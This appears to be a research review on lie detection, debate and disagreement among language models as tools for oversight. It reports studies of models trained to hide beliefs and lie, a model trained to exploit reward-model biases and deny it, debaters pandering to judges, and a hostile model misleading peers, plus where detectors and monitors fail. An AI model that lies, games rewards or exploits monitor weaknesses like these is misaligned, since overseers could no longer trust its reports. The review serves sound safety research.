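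Part of the fall comes from the alarm threshold, which the researchers set so that each of these detectors flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. On the trained liars, the Apollo probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but the threshold was in the wrong place to separate them. A better threshold would help the unrelated-questions detector less, because its AUROC was only 0.62.

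Training also doesn't fully explain the failures. When Cooney and colleagues used only a prompt to make ordinary models keep the secret about gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again did little better than chance. These two detectors seem to have trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe, however, scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did cause its decline.

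The chain-of-thought judge did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But to make sure the models were really lying, the researchers had discarded responses whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. This made the remaining lies unusually easy to detect for a judge that reads the reasoning. A model whose reasoning didn't reveal the hidden belief would be a harder test.

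### How anyone knows what a model believes

The researchers filtered the responses because testing a lie detector requires statements known to be lies, and identifying a lie requires knowing what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, but it may also have come to believe it, or have learned the phrase as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found only limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said, so a detector that didn't flag them may have been right.

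One way to check whether a model holds a belief is to see whether it uses that belief without being asked about it. To translate "I went to the bakery" into French, for example, a model has to choose a gender for the speaker, because the past participle changes with it. If the model writes the feminine *allée* and then denies knowing the user's gender, the contradiction suggests that it is hiding a belief. On tasks like this that weren't in the training data, the version built on Qwen 3.6 acted on its hidden belief 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the version built on Qwen 3.5. One of the earlier models, trained to treat the user as female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

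This evidence is good but circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method can detect, which leaves out the best-hidden lies, the ones that matter most. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't justify a confident claim that a model has no hidden goal. They think the detectors could more plausibly help as one auditing tool among several.

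Role-play also makes it unclear whose belief counts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. One model said that the government had filmed the Moon landing on a set when it was playing a conspiracy theorist, but said that the landing was real when it was answering as an ordinary assistant.

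They call the first answer a lie because it contradicts what the assistant consistently says. Cooney and colleagues are less sure about such cases because a model in a role may sincerely adopt the character's beliefs, in which case its answer isn't a lie by their definition. The same question arises when a debater argues for a false side that the organiser assigned. A role can change what a model asserts as well as what it refuses, so an operator who compares answers across roles will find contradictions even when nobody is trying to deceive.

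Whatever the right definition, the probes should at least be able to tell the Moon answers apart. Most of the earlier probes seemed to do so on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the false answers all followed a persona prompt and the true ones all followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which means it tended to give true answers higher lie scores than false ones. Some other probes also dropped below chance, while two hardly changed.

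Another experiment suggests why. The researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate "[11]" as more truthful. In the usual training examples, a model that lies is also breaking a rule it normally follows, so the probes had partly learned to detect disobedience.

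Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe with added examples in which the model has to give a wrong answer in order to obey. Its AUROC on the shared persona prompts was 0.976. It also got a perfect score on the tests for misleading patterns, though that is less impressive because they designed its training data to remove those patterns. The probes read internal activity rather than comparing answers, but either method can separate lies from honest answers very well in a test where lying always comes with something else, and fail when one occurs without the other.

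### Giving the model a second persona

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) deliberately create a difference between personas. They train a second, honest persona to review the first one's answer, using what the network computed while producing it.

The second persona is a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers the user, so it can't affect that answer. The system then turns them on and inserts a short instruction to review the answer honestly. The model writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL, and the system removes the review before the conversation continues.

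A stronger model wrote the tasks used to train the honest persona, giving each task two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged misbehaviour. If the task was to give feedback on an essay, for example, the second set might include an instruction not to upset the writer. The stronger model had the answers to both versions when it wrote the reviews that the persona learned to imitate, so it had information that someone reading a single answer wouldn't have.

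The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up biases in its *reward model*, the program that scores answers during training. One supposed bias favours answers that give countries' populations in brackets, even when irrelevant. The researchers had also trained the model to deny exploiting these biases. Half of the answers in the test exploited one of them.

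| Reviewer | Misbehaviour caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the honest persona | 0% | 0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| Honest persona, version with the most detections and fewest false alarms among them | 96.6% | 4.7% |
| Honest persona, three other versions | 78.0% to 96.6% | 4.4% to 22.0% |

The written reviews are the best evidence that the persona has access to hidden knowledge. They often mentioned the made-up biases, which didn't appear in the persona's training data. In some cases, the persona listed these biases even when the researchers activated it in an empty conversation and asked it to talk about itself.

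But surface clues also explain some of the detections. The ordinary Llama had no information about the biases and still flagged 46.1% of the bad answers, so many of them must have looked odd. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, Dietz and colleagues mismatched the instructions and the answers to measure how much this worsened the reviews. They estimate that surface clues and knowledge of the model's own reasoning contributed about equally, though they call the estimate approximate. The main results may also be slightly inflated, because they come from the best of two to four review instructions for each version.

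The second persona was very bad at noticing fabricated statistics unless its training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false. If so, the second persona has no hidden belief to report, and neither a review nor three neutral questions can reveal a contradiction.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in the test. If 100 out of 10,000 answers were bad, the version with a 96.6% detection rate would catch about 97 of them. It would also flag about 465 of the 9,900 good answers, so only about 17% of its alarms would be real. In informal tests on politically sensitive topics, the honest persona reliably reported political bias in a model known to have it. Dietz and colleagues did not measure how often the persona would report bias in a balanced answer to a contested question.

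## What does disagreement between AI debaters tell a judge?

An operator who suspects that a model is lying can ask another model to argue against it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) developed this idea into a training method for models that know more than their supervisors. A person who can't check such a model's answer alone may still be able to tell which of two models has the better argument.

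### The debate game

The game has five steps.

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each model states its answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. Only one model can win, so training pushes each of them to maximise its chance of winning.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one model resigns because it doesn't expect to change the judge's mind again. If Alice proposes Hawaii instead, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali beats Alaska.

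In a debate, the disagreement shows the judge what to check. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice then has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. After about 20 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers are quick to check.

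Real debates depend on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. In their small experiment, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program, and the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. That test was easier than a debate in words, because the debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them.

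### Assigned and chosen sides

In the original debate game, each model picks its own answer, but many later experiments assign the debaters opposite sides, so they disagree whatever the question. If the question has a known answer, the organiser has told one debater to make a false answer convincing, and the judge has to work out which debater that is. If the question is contested, both debaters may be defending reasonable views.

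The side an AI debater chooses can be informative, but only if it reflects the model's own view. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and opinion questions. They kept the 145 on which each model's view stayed the same after rewording. Each model then chose a side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own. For example, one model that put duty ahead of revenge read that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to prefer, but rarely switched without a description. Organisers who want the choice of side to be informative should therefore not tell debaters what the judge thinks.

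Instructions about tone can also produce most of the disagreement that debaters express. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions and labeled how far they agreed with each message they answered. When told to seek common ground, they strongly agreed with 71% to 96% of messages, depending on the group, but when told to stress-test each position, they strongly agreed with 10% to 19%. Yet in at least 92% of comparisons, a model's final answer to the original question matched its first.

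### Looking for signs in the arguments

When the organiser assigns the sides, a judge can still look for signs of sincerity in the arguments. Carro and colleagues found that all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. They measured this with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the chance that a debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

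A 100-point lead in rating means a 64% chance of winning. Every model had a higher rating when it argued for the side it agreed with.

The judge in these debates, a small model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have shared the debaters' views. When both debaters spoke at the same time, it favoured the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing. Some of the dilemmas were also one-sided, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. Most models would presumably say no, and a judge that agreed would pick the sincere side even if that side's arguments were no better.

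A judge can also mistake debating skill for sincerity. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates even though it argued both sides of each question. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. A judge who wants to detect sincerity should therefore have two copies of the same model speak at the same time.

A judge who rewards good writing may even end up favouring the insincere side. The researchers had another model compare arguments that a single debater had made for and against its own view. That model rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence.

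Concessions are another possible sign, but organisers often forbid them. Carro and colleagues told their debaters never to concede. A later paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), required each debater to stick to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. That drift could have been useful evidence for a judge.

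Qian let models concede points and found that they sometimes changed their answers as well. Models that strongly agreed with a partner's partly critical reply switched their answers every time when both were OpenAI models, and 55% of the time in groups that mixed developers. Models that partly disagreed with such a reply switched at most 3.1% of the time. Other concessions changed only a model's reasons. In a debate over the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls, one model accepted two corrections to its argument but still completely disagreed with the claim.

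### How people change their minds

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether human judges benefit from debates between AIs that are assigned opposite sides. They asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The judges gave an answer, questioned either two debaters or a single AI adviser over three rounds, and then answered again. The adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, so it was wrong about half the time. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after the questioning, over 448 debate sessions and 448 adviser sessions.

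| Judges | With a debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate clearly beat the adviser for judges with mainstream views, but its advantage for sceptics could be due to chance. The adviser did the most damage when it argued against judges who started with the right answer, about half of whom switched to the wrong one. In a debate, the other debater could defend the right answer.

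A judge's change of mind shows that an argument was persuasive, but not that it was right. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that after a debate, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time when they changed their answer and about 73% of the time when they kept it. With a single adviser, only about 40% of changed answers were right.

Judges' confidence was a slightly better guide after a debate than after talking to an adviser. Their average Brier score, the squared gap between their stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after a debate, compared with 0.335 after talking to an adviser. Lower is better, but someone who always gave 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was only slightly informative even after a debate.

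The claims in this study are controversial among the public, but the researchers could find the answer to each in scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. The study is good evidence that debate can help people judge disputed facts, but it doesn't show what a judge should conclude when informed people disagree.

### Human and AI judges compared

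In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues assigned 507 people to several kinds of debate and discussion. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known facts from ten areas of science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The researchers also gave the debates to AI judges. The table shows the results for people who judged alone and for AI judges that the researchers had not told what to believe.

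| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the decline for Gemma. People improved the most, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only slightly above it. After the debate, most of the AI judges were still far more accurate than people, probably because they had seen the relevant facts in training.

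In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about AI judges. They had one model, the proposer, solve a programming problem or visual puzzle and defend its solution. A critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score was the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings of strong models with weaker judges, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing only the proposer. In the other two, it made no measurable difference.

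Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The critic's opening message produced nearly all of the improvement, and leaving out the later exchanges made no measurable difference. The critic's free choice to agree or disagree therefore gave judges information that an assigned disagreement can't.

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the criticism instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held in the two pairings that showed no improvement. When one of those judges, gpt-oss-20B, reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the solution itself in 82% of the reviewed cases. With a critic, this fell to 31%. The experiment can't show whether one condition matters more than the other, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed together.

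The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because they use different baselines. Carro and colleagues compare a judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy beforehand, whereas Elasky and colleagues compare debate with hearing from one side. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 79.0% after a debate and to 76.6% after hearing from a single adviser, so debate looks slightly better by the second comparison, though the difference could be chance.

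The tasks also differ. A judge can test a critic's objection to a program by working through an example, but it can check a claim about aviation history only against its own memory. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters' sides, whereas Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose. Human judges may have gained more because the debaters knew things the judges didn't. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the debaters also had reference sources to cite.

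Results also differ on how human-like beliefs affect AI judges' accuracy. Rahman and colleagues found that giving judges such beliefs raised their accuracy after a debate from 69.8% to 78.5%. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about the topic, the judges ended up about as accurate as people. The instructions may have caused part of this result, because the judges were supposed to answer from the assigned belief but also to give it up if the arguments were strong enough.

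### How discussion erases disagreement

In another kind of debate, the judges discuss the answer among themselves. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether computer programs were correct. The models first voted independently. In each of three further rounds, each model saw the other six verdicts and short excerpts of the reasoning, then voted again. Shu checked the verdicts by running the programs through a full set of tests.

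On the 291 programs that Shu could follow through every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion, and to 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. By the end, it was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous.

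The lost dissent was a weaker warning than these counts suggest. The judges initially split on about 176 of the 291 programs, and the majority was wrong on 9% of those, compared with 7% of the programs on which they agreed. A close vote was a stronger warning. In the first vote on all 600 programs, the majority was right on 65.3% of four-to-three splits and 85.5% of the rest. After two rounds of discussion, no four-to-three splits remained among the 291 programs.

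To find out why the judges converged, Shu repeated the first round of discussion with different information. The next table covers the 280 programs with usable answers in every version.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First vote) | 43% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 84% |
| Random verdicts presented as the other judges' | 78% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 90% |
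| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

Most of the convergence happened without any contact between the judges, so persuasion can't explain it. Seeing other verdicts mainly affected which way the judges moved. In the real discussion, 96.3% of changed votes went towards the majority the judge had seen, compared with 89.5% when the verdicts were random.

An operator should therefore record the judges' votes and run any independent checks before the judges discuss the case or are asked to reconsider. Shu tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of a program's tests, which can change the outcome only when the vote is four to three. This changed 8 of 2,037 decisions when done before the discussion, all for the better, and none when done after it.

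The exact size of the collapse is uncertain because Shu had to drop programs when a judge's answer was unreadable, which happened more often on programs that divided the panel. However, the same pattern appeared when Shu left out the judge that gave most of the unreadable answers, and in a smaller test on mathematics problems.

Models changed their answers at fairly similar rates in Shu's and Qian's studies, although Qian's finding that they rarely do so seems to contradict Shu's. In Shu's first round of discussion, 11.8% of votes changed. With seven judges, that is an average of 0.8 changes per program, which is enough to remove many lone dissents. Qian's models ended with a different answer in 3% to 8% of comparisons, after discussing opinion questions that have no correct answer to converge on.

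Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment also supports using separate votes. When they combined the votes of people who had watched a debate, the group's accuracy was 62.5%, up from 43.1% before the debate. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Letting people talk after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it.

AI judges tended to conform when they discussed a debate. In panels of three copies of one model, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges changed their answer. Panels that mixed different models did better, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the judges in mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from using different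 models.

### When one participant is hostile

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three models that solved hard mathematics problems and revised their answers over five rounds. In each group, two models were copies of Llama 3.1 70B. The third was another honest Llama, an honest model from a different family (gpt-oss-120B), or a version of gpt-oss-120B that tried to mislead the others. The first two columns of figures describe the honest models' first chance to revise.

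| Third participant | Answers changed | Changes that ended in a wrong answer | Final accuracy of honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Llama | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Hostile gpt-oss | 44% | 90% | 22% |

When a hostile model joined the debate, the honest models moved to a wrong answer on about 40% of their chances to revise, compared with 11% when the third debater was another honest Llama. The gap arose because they changed their answers more than three times as often with the hostile model present. The share of changes that ended in a wrong answer was almost the same in both groups, so that measure alone makes the attack look harmless.

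This affects the advice an operator should take from the study. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely an outside model would have to be hostile before adding it did more harm than good, using the formula

benefit if honest / (benefit if honest + harm if hostile)

With their measure, the share of changes that end in a wrong answer, the break-even point is about 98%. An honest outsider raises final accuracy by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20, so with that measure the break-even point is 29/49, or about 59%. Adding an outsider would usually still be worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin.

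An honest model from a different family also seemed to protect groups that had a hostile member. When all three models were honest Llamas, at least one honest model later switched to a wrong answer on 13.6% of the problems that all the honest models had initially got right. This rose to 30.8% when one Llama was hostile, and fell to 6.1% when an honest gpt-oss replaced one of the two honest Llamas, with the hostile Llama still present. The last figure includes gpt-oss's own answers, so part of the improvement may come from gpt-oss being better at mathematics.

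### When the group is biased

A group can also go wrong when its members present the same evidence differently. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, had five models discuss 100 cases in which the available documents mixed safe and dangerous advice. Another model, the arbiter, read the discussion and made the final decision. When the members had equal status and a balanced share of the evidence, the arbiter never adopted the dangerous advice. The arbiter adopted that advice in every case when three of the five members argued for it, in every case when its supporters sounded more certain than their opponents, and in 86% of cases when a supporter had an impressive job title.

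Groups of five were no safer than groups of three, for which the corresponding figures were 68%, 33% and 14%. In groups of either size, one member arguing for the dangerous advice without a title or special confidence had almost no effect.

These arbiters could still see that the members disagreed, but they gave too much weight to how many members held a view, their status and their tone. Mao and colleagues had the arbiter decide from the documents before it read the discussion, removed names and titles from the transcript, and let the arbiter change its decision only if the discussion revealed new evidence. The arbiter then adopted the dangerous advice in at most 2% of cases in any condition. Deciding before reading the discussion appeared to matter most. In a separate comparison, the highest rate of adopting the dangerous advice was 5% with all these safeguards and 16% without the early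 decision.

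## Do models disagree where the question itself is open?

Models on a panel can disagree because the question has more than one defensible answer, even when none of them is hostile or biased. Researchers who build labelled datasets often see the same problem among human annotators, who give different labels to the same text when asked, for example, whether it is hateful or harmless. The usual remedy was to keep the majority's label and treat the others as mistakes.

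### When human annotators disagree

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that many of these differences are not mistakes. It uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right, and it cites a study in which at least 20% of the examples had more than one plausible label. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), people disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two collections of judgements about chatbot answers. Errors from causes such as carelessness explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

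*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two causes of disagreement among annotators. They may have different views about which label is correct, or apply the same view unreliably. Models can disagree for similar reasons.

Some newer datasets keep every annotator's label. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions. They answered 14 questions about each opinion, such as whether it interpreted the law by its text or by its purpose, and could also choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". On average, two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. Agreement was about 81% on the easiest question, but only 51% on whether an opinion favoured treating everyone identically or correcting for disadvantage.

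The researchers put the same questions to ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three had given different answers. A model's answers can therefore reflect human doubt, but this result doesn't show whether different models disagree on the same questions.

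### Models split on texts that divide people

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this directly. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a politician's sentence contains moral rhetoric. For each task, 13 models and the three researchers themselves labelled the same 100 texts, using the same written instructions. The researchers didn't discuss difficult cases.

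If a share p of the models answers yes, their disagreement score is

2p(1 − p)

which runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.5 for an even split. When ten models say yes and three say no, for example, the score is 2 × 10/13 × 3/13, or 0.36.

The researchers also measured how often each model agreed with a person. If three people split on a yes-or-no question, any model must disagree with at least one of them, so a simple comparison would be unfair. They therefore used only two of the people to decide whether a text was clear or divisive, then compared the model's label with the third person's. They repeated this with each of the three people as the third.

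| Measure | Tasks | Texts on which people agreed | Texts on which people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement score between models | Seven with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Disagreement score between models | Seven with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |
| Model agrees with the person set aside | Seven with higher human agreement | 89% | 66% |
| Model agrees with the person set aside | Seven with lower human agreement | 81% | 65% |

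Multiplying the scores by 13/12 gives the fraction of model pairs that disagree. Two models picked at random disagreed on 8% to 9% of the texts on which people agreed, and on 26% to 27% of the texts that divided people. These were ordinary political texts, not attacks on a model, so an operator who flagged every difference between two such models would raise false alarms about three times as often on the divisive texts as on the others.

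Models also disagree about texts that people agree on. People split on 395 of the 1,400 texts. Judging by the scores, those texts produced about 55% of the disagreement between models, and the rest came from texts that all three people had labelled the same way.

Three graduate students are also a narrow sample of people. As a check, the researchers recruited five specialists in the subjects of two of the studies. For each study, the specialists labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time when the models agreed most and 60% of the time when they agreed least. This small test is especially useful to an operator, who sees the models disagree first and has to guess whether people would too.

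Varying the instructions given to one model had a similar effect. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models with 64 versions of each task's instructions, and six changed their answers more on texts that divided people. Repeating the same prompt was less informative. Over ten runs, GPT-OSS-20B gave more than one label to 41% of the divisive texts and 11% of the others, but Gemma 3 27B did so for 2% of the divisive texts and 1% of the others. An operator who sampled Gemma repeatedly would get few false alarms but also almost no sign that people disagree.

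Some of these disagreements came from unclear instructions. For one task, the researchers rewrote the instructions with sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people then rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people, while two small older models agreed less. The improvement among people may be somewhat inflated, because the same people wrote and applied the new rules. Still, the result suggests that the 14 tasks mix ambiguous questions with contested ones, and the study can't show how much each contributes to the disagreement.

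### Predicting how people will divide

If a model could predict which questions divide people, an operator could give less weight to disagreement between models on those questions. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict how much people disagree when labelling hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They measured disagreement as variance, which is p(1 − p) when a share p of people gives a text a certain label, and correlated the variance that models predicted with the actual variance.

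The best prompted model reached a correlation of 0.46 on hate speech, so its predictions accounted for about 21% of the variation in spread. On helpfulness, the best correlation was 0.23. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels did better on hate speech, at 0.55, but its correlation on helpfulness was close to zero, at 0.02.

Models did better when the researchers asked them what proportion of people would choose a label than when they asked ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. Asking for the proportion gave a better correlation in 95% of 120 comparisons. Many disagreement detectors work more like the repeated questioning. A model that gives the same answer ten times may therefore be reporting the majority view on a question that divides people almost evenly.

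Training a model to reason didn't solve the problem. Ni and colleagues compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose training rewards answers a program can check, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On texts that strongly divided people, the reasoning models' predictions were closer to the real split in only 9 of 50 comparisons. The researchers read 40 cases where the two kinds of model differed and found that the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the labelling rules the same way. These models are now old, so current ones may do better.

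### Changing the wording of political and moral questions

Some detectors reword a prompt and treat a changed answer as suspicious. They will raise extra false alarms if models' answers to contested questions are unusually sensitive to wording. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) provides some evidence of this sensitivity. It used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to compare a model's answers to paraphrases, translations and related questions. Models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

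GPT-4 labeled which topics were controversial, though people's ratings broadly agreed with its labels. Models that had not been trained to chat were about equally consistent on every topic, so chat training may cause the extra inconsistency on controversial topics. The larger models were at least as consistent as the human participants.

More recent models mostly keep their moral verdicts when only the wording changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families on ten pairs of paraphrased dilemmas, and each model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine pairs. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used medical cases in which two values conflict. Paraphrasing a case changed fewer than 9% of decisions by three leading models, and asking again changed 3%. Reversing the ethical content of a case changed far more decisions,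 as it should.

Other changes matter more than paraphrasing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing the setting a model was working in shifted its preferences about three times as far as rewording the question. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, using several kinds of prompting, including different languages. The model's position changed at least once in 98 of the 216 model-issue pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which larger models were more stable but still reacted to paraphrases and to the order of the answer options.

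A detector that makes only light edits should therefore raise fewer false alarms on contested questions than one that changes the language, the setting or the order of the options. But training a model to be more stable doesn't necessarily improve its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of two options changed 14.3% of a model's verdicts on difficult moral dilemmas. Further training cut this to 6.6%. But when the same dispute was told from each side, the trained model still sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before the training.

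### Several correct answers and several readings

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Don't You Know?* that two kinds of question skew uncertainty scores in opposite directions. One kind has a single reading but many correct answers, such as "Name an animal that lives in the desert." The other kind includes the US Open question, which has two readings with one correct answer each.

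The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions, and people checked every one. The first question in each set, such as which football club was the first to win three named European tournaments, has a single correct answer. The second accepts any of several answers, such as either of the main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out something essential, for example by replacing the tournaments' names with "those tournaments". The researchers put the questions to five models and calculated 16 uncertainty scores for the answers.

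Having several correct answers raised the scores. A common score is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives an answer. If a question has N equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 1/N, each one scores log₂ N. With eight desert animals, that is 3 bits, the same as a blind guess among eight options. Repeated samples also name different animals, so a consistency check also fails to distinguish these correct answers from guesses.

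The next table shows how this affects *semantic entropy*, the entropy of sampled answers after they are grouped by meaning. The figures are *prediction–rejection ratios*, which measure how much the remaining answers improve when an operator discards the most uncertain ones first. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0. In the last column, answering an ambiguous question counts as an error, and asking for clarification counts as correct.

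| Model | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Most of the fall in the second column comes from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, the two most accurate models. They may be able to give more of the valid answers, which would make their correct answers more varied. GPT-4.1 also got only 44 of these questions wrong, so a few errors can change its figure a lot.

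Earlier results conflict as well. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) cites one study in which uncertainty scores became almost random on ambiguous questions, and another in which entropy and consistency still worked when questions had several answers.

The models failed differently on questions with missing information, usually picking one interpretation and answering instead of asking for clarification. Llama 3.1 8B asked 3.5% of the time, Qwen 0.7%, and the other three models never did. The prompt discouraged asking because it requested a short answer and nothing else. The models often answered consistently and with high probability. Their uncertainty scores tended to be lower than for wrong answers to clear questions, so an alarm set to catch wrong answers would miss many of the ambiguous questions. This comparison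 doesn't show that models are more certain about ambiguous questions than about clear ones they can answer.

### Calm panels on open questions

If one model settles on a reading, sampling it again won't reveal the ambiguity. Asking other models helps only if some of them choose a different reading. Suppose each of four models independently has a 90% chance of taking the US Open question to be about tennis. All four will then choose tennis about 66% of the time, and the operator will see no sign that the question could be about golf. Goloburda and colleagues studied each model separately, so their results don't show how often all the models in a real panel choose the same reading.

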